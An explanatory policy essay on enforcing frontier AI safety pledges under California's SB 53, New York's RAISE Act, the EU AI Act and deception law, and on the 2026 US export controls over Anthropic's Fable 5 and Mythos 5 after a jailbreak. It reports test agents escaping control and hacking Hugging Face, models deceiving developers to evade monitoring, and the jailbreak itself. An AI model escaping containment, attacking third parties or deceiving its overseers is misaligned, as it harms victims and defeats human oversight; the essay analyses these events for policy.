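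SB 53 also lets a company change its published promises. The company must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. A company can therefore retreat from a promise, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause, provided it does so openly. The 30-day period seems to leave a gap, since a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model and tell the public a few weeks later.

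By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models. The company may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

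SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. For example, if an executive tells a reporter that the company has finished its biological tests, knowing that it hasn't, the company may be liable even if it never promised to run them. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

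### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

The law requires developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, sets out the later items on the list and what a report must contain. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
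3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report includes the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These incidents are a much narrower class of events than the malicious activity that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to report to the federal government.

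Only the fourth kind can include an event that causes no injury or damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The same amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and added the exception for good-faith statements. Legislators may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every odd result, but AI companies can keep most of their near misses private, even though investigators of air accidents learn a great deal from near misses.

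SB 53 relies mainly on employees to reveal breaches that a company does not report. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

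Only the attorney general can enforce the fines, which can reach $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis written before the final vote, lists failure to follow the company's own framework among the grounds for a penalty. Nobody routinely inspects the company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complains that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

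### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act began as a stricter law, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's SB 53, with a few important differences. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

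The amendment replaced a threshold based on computing with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives it as 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A company that operates in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline and send California much the same report.

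A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can also make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk. The power to make rules may turn out to be the most useful difference from California's law, because the office could respond to vague frameworks by requiring more detail without waiting for a new statute.

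### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union starts with duties set by law rather than by the company. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

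"Assess and reduce the risks" is a broad instruction, so the Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to carry it out. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to persuade the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

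Under that chapter, a company writes its own framework, defines its own levels of risk and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the framework, and a report on each model, to the Commission's AI Office. This resembles the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can reject the company's judgement because the Act itself requires the company to reduce risk, whatever its framework contains. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework complies with the law in California but may still violate it in the EU.

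The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can authorities enforce it? | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 2 August 2026 |
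| Who has the main duties? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The company, in its framework | The company, though a state office can add rules | The company at first, subject to the Commission's review |
| How soon must a company report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
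| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about cases in which their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the first test of the new powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a later Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

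The case may depend on an exemption for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested whether the Act applies, because the companies were still testing the models involved. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers everything before release, the EU cannot regulate the stage at which these attacks arose. Otherwise, the companies will have to show how they contain unreleased models.

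### Deception law

A company can be liable for a broken pledge even where no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices across the United States, and the states have similar laws. The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but in the 1990s websites began to publish privacy policies voluntarily. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misrepresenting what it did with its users' information. Once GeoCities chose to describe its practices, it had to do so truthfully. In a first case, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, but violating that order can bring a large penalty. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 order.

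The wording of a safety pledge affects how easily this law can be applied to it. "We run experimental models in an isolated environment" describes a present fact, so it is deceptive if the isolation has a known gap. It is harder to apply the law to "We will publish our test results." Failing to publish them a year later is not in itself deceptive, but the promise was deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, and it becomes deceptive if the company leaves it on its website after abandoning it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false.

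Several authorities and advocates have invoked consumer protection law against OpenAI. In *In re OpenAI* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to treat the company's conduct as unfair and deceptive. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while "suppressing internal safety warnings", as the Florida Attorney General's Office put it in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the suit relies on the state's ordinary law on deceptive trade practices.

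Deception law is best suited to risks to a company's customers. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of a safety claim can say that the claim misled them, but someone who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped cause probably never read the developer's framework. Deception law also does even less than SB 53 to keep a pledge in place, because a company that honestly announces weaker safeguards deceives nobody.

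### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breach

A hypothetical company gains $70 million by skipping the tests it promised and releasing a model several weeks earlier, and the authorities have a 50 percent chance of finding out. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation is at most $500,000. The company would profit even if detection were certain. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $140 million to make the breach unprofitable.

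If the EU's rules applied and the company's yearly turnover were $50 billion, the maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. Half of that is $750 million, more than ten times the gain. The maximum fine would deter the breach even if the chance of detection were only 5 percent. In the original example, the Commission would need to impose less than a tenth of the maximum.

Prosecutors in California could count a skipped test, a false report about it and a misleading interview as separate violations, but the maximum penalty for ten violations would still be only $10 million. Penalties under deception law can add up faster. California's Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation, but one marketing campaign can contain many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, under that law and the state's false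 advertising law, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

A law with small fines can still deter breaches if it makes exposure more likely. Suppose that exposure would cost the company in the example a further $150 million in lost contracts and legal fees, bringing its total loss under SB 53 to $151 million. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is about $30 million and the breach is still profitable, but at 50 percent the expected loss rises to $75.5 million and the breach is no longer profitable. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from the lost contracts and legal fees, but the law's rules on incidents, whistleblowers and false statements raise the chance of exposure. On this view, the main weakness of California's law is the lack of routine inspection, more than the size of its fines.

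Research on air pollution supports the emphasis on detection. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to when they had a poor record of compliance.

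Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. The formula cannot account for this because it assumes that a company responds only to expected cost. They explain the finding by arguing that some organisations regulate themselves because they think it right, and that heavy-handed threats can undermine this motive. They conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

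This evidence is encouraging for a law that turns willing companies' promises into duties, but less so for a law that does the same with unwilling companies. It also comes from an industry where inspectors can measure emissions, and frontier AI has no equivalent measurement.

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

If a company is liable only for what it wrote, its lawyers will advise it to write less. A company that promised extra filters for any model scoring above 60 percent can be found in breach, unlike a rival that says only that it "considers" biological risks. Enforcement might then punish the most open companies and encourage the others to be vague.

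A similar worry applies to the ban on false statements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies are now safest if they avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens this objection, and large developers cannot stay silent anyway, because they have to publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments. But a company's lawyers may well object to an employee speaking frankly in an interview.

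SB 53 offers some protection against empty frameworks. A company has to cover all ten topics, including thresholds and the security of its weights, and it has to publicly justify any material change, such as replacing a number with "as appropriate". Customers and staff can also compare frameworks, and some will prefer a developer that makes specific commitments. These protections make vagueness easier to notice but do not prohibit it, so a company could probably comply by describing its approach to outside evaluation in one bland paragraph.

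A company can also make precise promises in one document and cautious ones in another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is a sensible way to experiment with ambitious promises, but the best-known promises may not be the easiest for the attorney general to enforce. The ban on false statements still covers what the company tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

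The objection grows stronger as the maximum fine rises. With a maximum of $1 million, a precise promise adds little to a large company's legal risk, so the company has little reason to remove it. If California raised the maximum to 3 percent of turnover and changed nothing else, breaking a precise promise could cost a large company more than a billion dollars, and vague wording would become much more attractive. Large fines therefore need to be paired with a minimum standard. The EU has one in Article 55 and the code, and New York's new office could write one.

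### What the first year of SB 53 shows

The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it on 10 November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed the law and ten months after it took effect. In its account, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check what the companies say. The resulting evidence is supposed to help legislators write better laws later.

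Trusting companies to keep their published promises is easier to arrange than checking whether they do. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, so California's answers will influence policy elsewhere.

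Three people who worked on the study took jobs with organisations it concerns after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The mix of later employers makes a slant towards one side less likely.

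Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the state will not publish its first yearly summary until 2027. Even then, a low number would be hard to interpret, since the law's definition of an incident leaves out most events that cause no injury.

California's suit against OpenAI shows the limits of that definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

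The attack was clearly a loss of control, but a loss of control counts as the third kind of critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and there was no sign of either. The attack also fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth kind might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the best-known AI safety failure of the year.

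The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than the frontier AI industry. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI told the public it tested agents under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. His case thus uses OpenAI's voluntary pledges about monitoring and secure test environments as evidence against the company.

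The older laws suit the attorney general in other ways. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices as well as pay penalties. The standard sanction under SB 53, by contrast, is a fine. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair and unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so Bonta does not have to show that Hugging Face relied on anything OpenAI had promised.

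The investigation gave the public new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and heavily edited messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If that is true, even an official with the power to demand documents has struggled to learn what happened inside a frontier company, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to have revealed more.

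OpenAI replied that it is working to address misaligned behaviour and that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply may help against the charge that its precautions were unreasonable, because courts often compare a company with its peers. It does not help against the charge of misleading the public, because if every company has trouble containing its models, a company that promised strict control should have known not to make that promise.

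A private suit over the same attack relies on different laws. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that a public interest law group sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. The group cites California's computer crime law and a new provision, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). If the group wins, a developer could be liable for an escaped model even if it never promised to contain it.

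## How the US government made access to two models conditional in June 2026

The laws in California, New York and the EU apply to every company that meets their definitions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export rules to block access to two models made by one company, Anthropic. It allowed access again 18 days later, after Anthropic made commitments about security. Some of these commitments resembled things Anthropic already did voluntarily, but the department now reserved the right to block the models again if Anthropic broke its commitments.

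### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one does this across a wide range of abilities.

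Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over that case a couple of weeks before imposing them.

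Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

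Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

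The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had permission to release Fable. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic said publicly at the launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

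### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick sent an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter is confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A chipmaker that receives one knows who its customer is and can comply by not shipping the order.

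The letter to Anthropic set out a licence requirement in several parts, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* goes through clause by clause:

1. The requirement covered two items, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.
2. It applied if Anthropic sent a model out of the United States, moved it between or within foreign countries, or released it to a foreign person inside the United States.
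3. Anthropic had to apply for a licence through an online portal before doing any of these things.
4. If it went ahead without a licence, it faced criminal and civil penalties.
5. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

The rule about foreigners inside the United States relies on the concept of a "deemed export". Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but a German engineer working at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa is not. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let some of its staff use the models they had helped to build.

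American customers were still legally allowed to use Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were American. A billing address or an internet connection can show what country a person is in but not their nationality, so Anthropic could not tell a French student in Boston from her American roommate. Every answer to the student might have been an unlicensed export. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking passports, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out the irony that a company with less respect for its users' privacy might have known their nationalities and kept the models available to many of them.

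The rule about foreigners led Anthropic to take the models down, which officials had unsuccessfully asked it to do earlier that day. It is unclear whether they expected the rule to have this effect.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government treated the jailbreak as a national security emergency. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

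Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by comparing Fable 5 with other models. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the much less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak would have given a Chinese intelligence officer nothing that was not already available in China.

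Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

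The comparison is strong evidence that the flaws Amazon found were not dangerous, but officials had reason to worry about what else the technique could do. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. A way around them could matter far more than a way around a weaker model's safeguards, even if the first person to use it found only trivial flaws. Testing weaker models on the same easy tasks cannot show how Fable would have behaved on hard ones.

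Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past the filters. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the department's own testers thought so highly of the original safeguards, the emergency was probably smaller than Lutnick's first letter implied.

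The lack of an agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity was part of the problem. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic also called the technique relatively simple. People who weigh the criteria differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

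#### What Anthropic could have done

Administration officials complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the jailbreak. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the block would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

Anthropic could not have trained a new filter in 90 minutes, but it could have suspended the model, as it did that evening. It resisted partly on principle, writing that a standard of recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a fair objection to a permanent rule, but a weaker reason to refuse a pause of a few days while both sides examined the evidence. However, Anthropic had no assurance that a pause would be short.

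The government also began with a demand that Anthropic probably could not meet. White House officials first told *WIRED* that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its guardrails, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Anthropic eventually supplied a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, so some ordinary coding and debugging tasks now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the technique was as harmless as Anthropic says, users lost some of Fable's usefulness for little extra safety.

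### How access came back

The Commerce Department restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list attached to the letter named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

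He also kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. According to the same letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Between 12 and 26 June, the government went from asking whether one jailbreak was dangerous to securing a role in Anthropic's releases.

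On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by Miller. The word "approve" is surprising because Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models only four weeks earlier, in Executive Order 14409.

### Two versions of the same terms

Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions three commitments by Anthropic, which the law firm Spencer Fane lists in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic published four commitments the same day. The two sets overlap, but the published ones are longer and in a different order.

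| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Closest commitment published by Anthropic | Detail that Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Rapid information sharing on safeguards | It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and let the government test the safeguards it builds in response |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Pre-release access and evaluation; a common industry bar | Government partners will get early access to some models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help; all developers should move towards a shared voluntary standard |
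| Inform the government of malicious activity | Rapid information sharing on safeguards | It will report significant misuse patterns, share its threat reports before publishing them and join a federal clearinghouse for software flaws |
| None | Dedicated resources for joint research | Anthropic will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power |

Anthropic wrote that the four commitments reflected both existing work and new proposals, but it did not say which parts were new. Pre-release testing is the clearest example of existing work. The company had worked with US government testers for nearly two years, and officials had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch that they later reversed. Anthropic newly promised "expanded" access and technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators.

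More of the information-sharing commitment is new. Anthropic already published reports on how people misuse its models, but officials will now see them first. The June executive order had created the clearinghouse only four weeks earlier. The research commitment goes furthest beyond the letter, which does not mention computing power, though Anthropic promised only a "significant" amount of it. The commitment to a common industry standard is closer to an ambition, because Anthropic cannot deliver the standard unless other companies agree.

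A company that writes the details of a vague agreement can choose details it is comfortable with. Anthropic's version is more specific than Lutnick's but narrower in places. Lutnick's letter refers to malicious activity in general, while Anthropic committed to reporting "significant" misuse patterns. The letter also covers current and future releases, whereas Anthropic offered early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, which could exclude a cheaper model that only matches an existing one.

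#### Why publish terms that the government left vague?

Vague wording helps a company that judges its own compliance, but in June the government became the judge, so vague wording let officials decide what counted as a breach. Anthropic reduced that discretion somewhat by publishing a more precise version of its commitments on the day the controls ended. If officials later accused the company of breaking its word, it could cite the published text and ask why nobody had objected. This would not be a legal defence, since Commerce never adopted the text, but it would make a weak accusation more embarrassing for officials.

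Anthropic also had to reassure customers and potential investors. A customer that builds its business on Fable needs to know that the model won't become unavailable again. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if the government could turn off its best products. A list of practical steps makes another shutdown look less likely to both groups.

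The commitment to an industry standard also serves a competitive purpose. Lutnick's terms applied only to Anthropic, which would put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", and if it gets them, it will already be doing much of what they require.

Publishing more promises than the letter required also carries a risk. Lutnick reserved the right to act if Anthropic broke "its commitments", which could plausibly include the four that the company published itself. For example, the letter does not require Anthropic to provide computing power, but an official who thought its contribution was too small could now call that a broken commitment.

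### The power to reimpose the licence requirement

At the end of the 30 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reconsider its decision and the need for a licence "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This clause makes the commitments conditions of access. The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's most advanced models off the market in an evening, whereas California has to go to court before it can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

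Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Suppose Anthropic notices suspicious activity, decides after a week that it is minor and does not report it. An official later learns of it and thinks Anthropic should have reported it the same day. The three commitments contain no deadline and no definition of malicious activity, so either side could be right. Under the clause, the official's view would prevail, and Anthropic might first learn of the disagreement from a letter reimposing the requirement.

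Commerce can also reimpose the requirement if "circumstances change". Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still lose access, which weakens its reason to keep them. Suppose that another block would cost the company $500 million, and that the chance of a block is 10 percent if it keeps its commitments and 60 percent if it breaks them. Keeping them then reduces its expected loss by $250 million. If officials might also impose a block for unrelated reasons, the chance could be 50 percent even when the company keeps its commitments. With the chance still 60 percent when it breaks them, keeping them reduces the expected loss by only $50 million. The company might do better to spend its money on staying friendly with officials. One person familiar with the June events predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

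There is a case for giving officials this much discretion. A dangerous jailbreak can spread online within hours, and a government that had to give 30 days' notice would leave the model available to attackers for a month. Detailed criteria might also miss threats nobody has thought of yet. These arguments justify acting before a hearing but not refusing one afterwards, since a short block followed by a prompt review would deal with most emergencies.

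Members of Congress from both parties raised similar concerns. In a letter of 18 June (US House of Representatives, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the controls, who would decide, and whether models with similar abilities would receive the same treatment. In an August letter (US Senate, 2026), five senators asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence and seek reconsideration. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when a company changes its model under the threat of export controls, as happened in the bargain that produced the 30 June terms.

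### Can Commerce control remote access?

The threat in the clause is more credible if Commerce had the legal power to impose the controls. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations allow it to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

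Both provisions concern exports, and a person who uses Fable never receives a copy of it. The user types a request, the model runs on a server, and an answer comes back over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The model's weights.** These are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
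- **The model's answers.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A recipe for soup would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This would cover everything that users did with Fable, and it is the hardest to describe as an export.

Lutnick's order named the models themselves, without singling out dangerous answers, and Anthropic had to treat all use by foreigners as covered. The department's export bureau had previously taken the opposite view of remote access, concluding in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests its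 members thought the department lacked that power.

Supporters of the order can reply that old opinions about office software should not decide how the government treats a model that can hack. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they are meant to govern. A foreign laboratory can also send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. On this view, anyone given access to a model also gets some of the technology inside it.

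According to the Harvard essay, the distillation argument is unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing the program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one. Another difficulty is that the provision on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order treated a Canadian customer the same way as a Russian spy.

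Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The objections look strongest for ordinary customers' use of Fable abroad, which is also where they matter most to the public. Commerce has a stronger case on foreign employees who can handle the weights.

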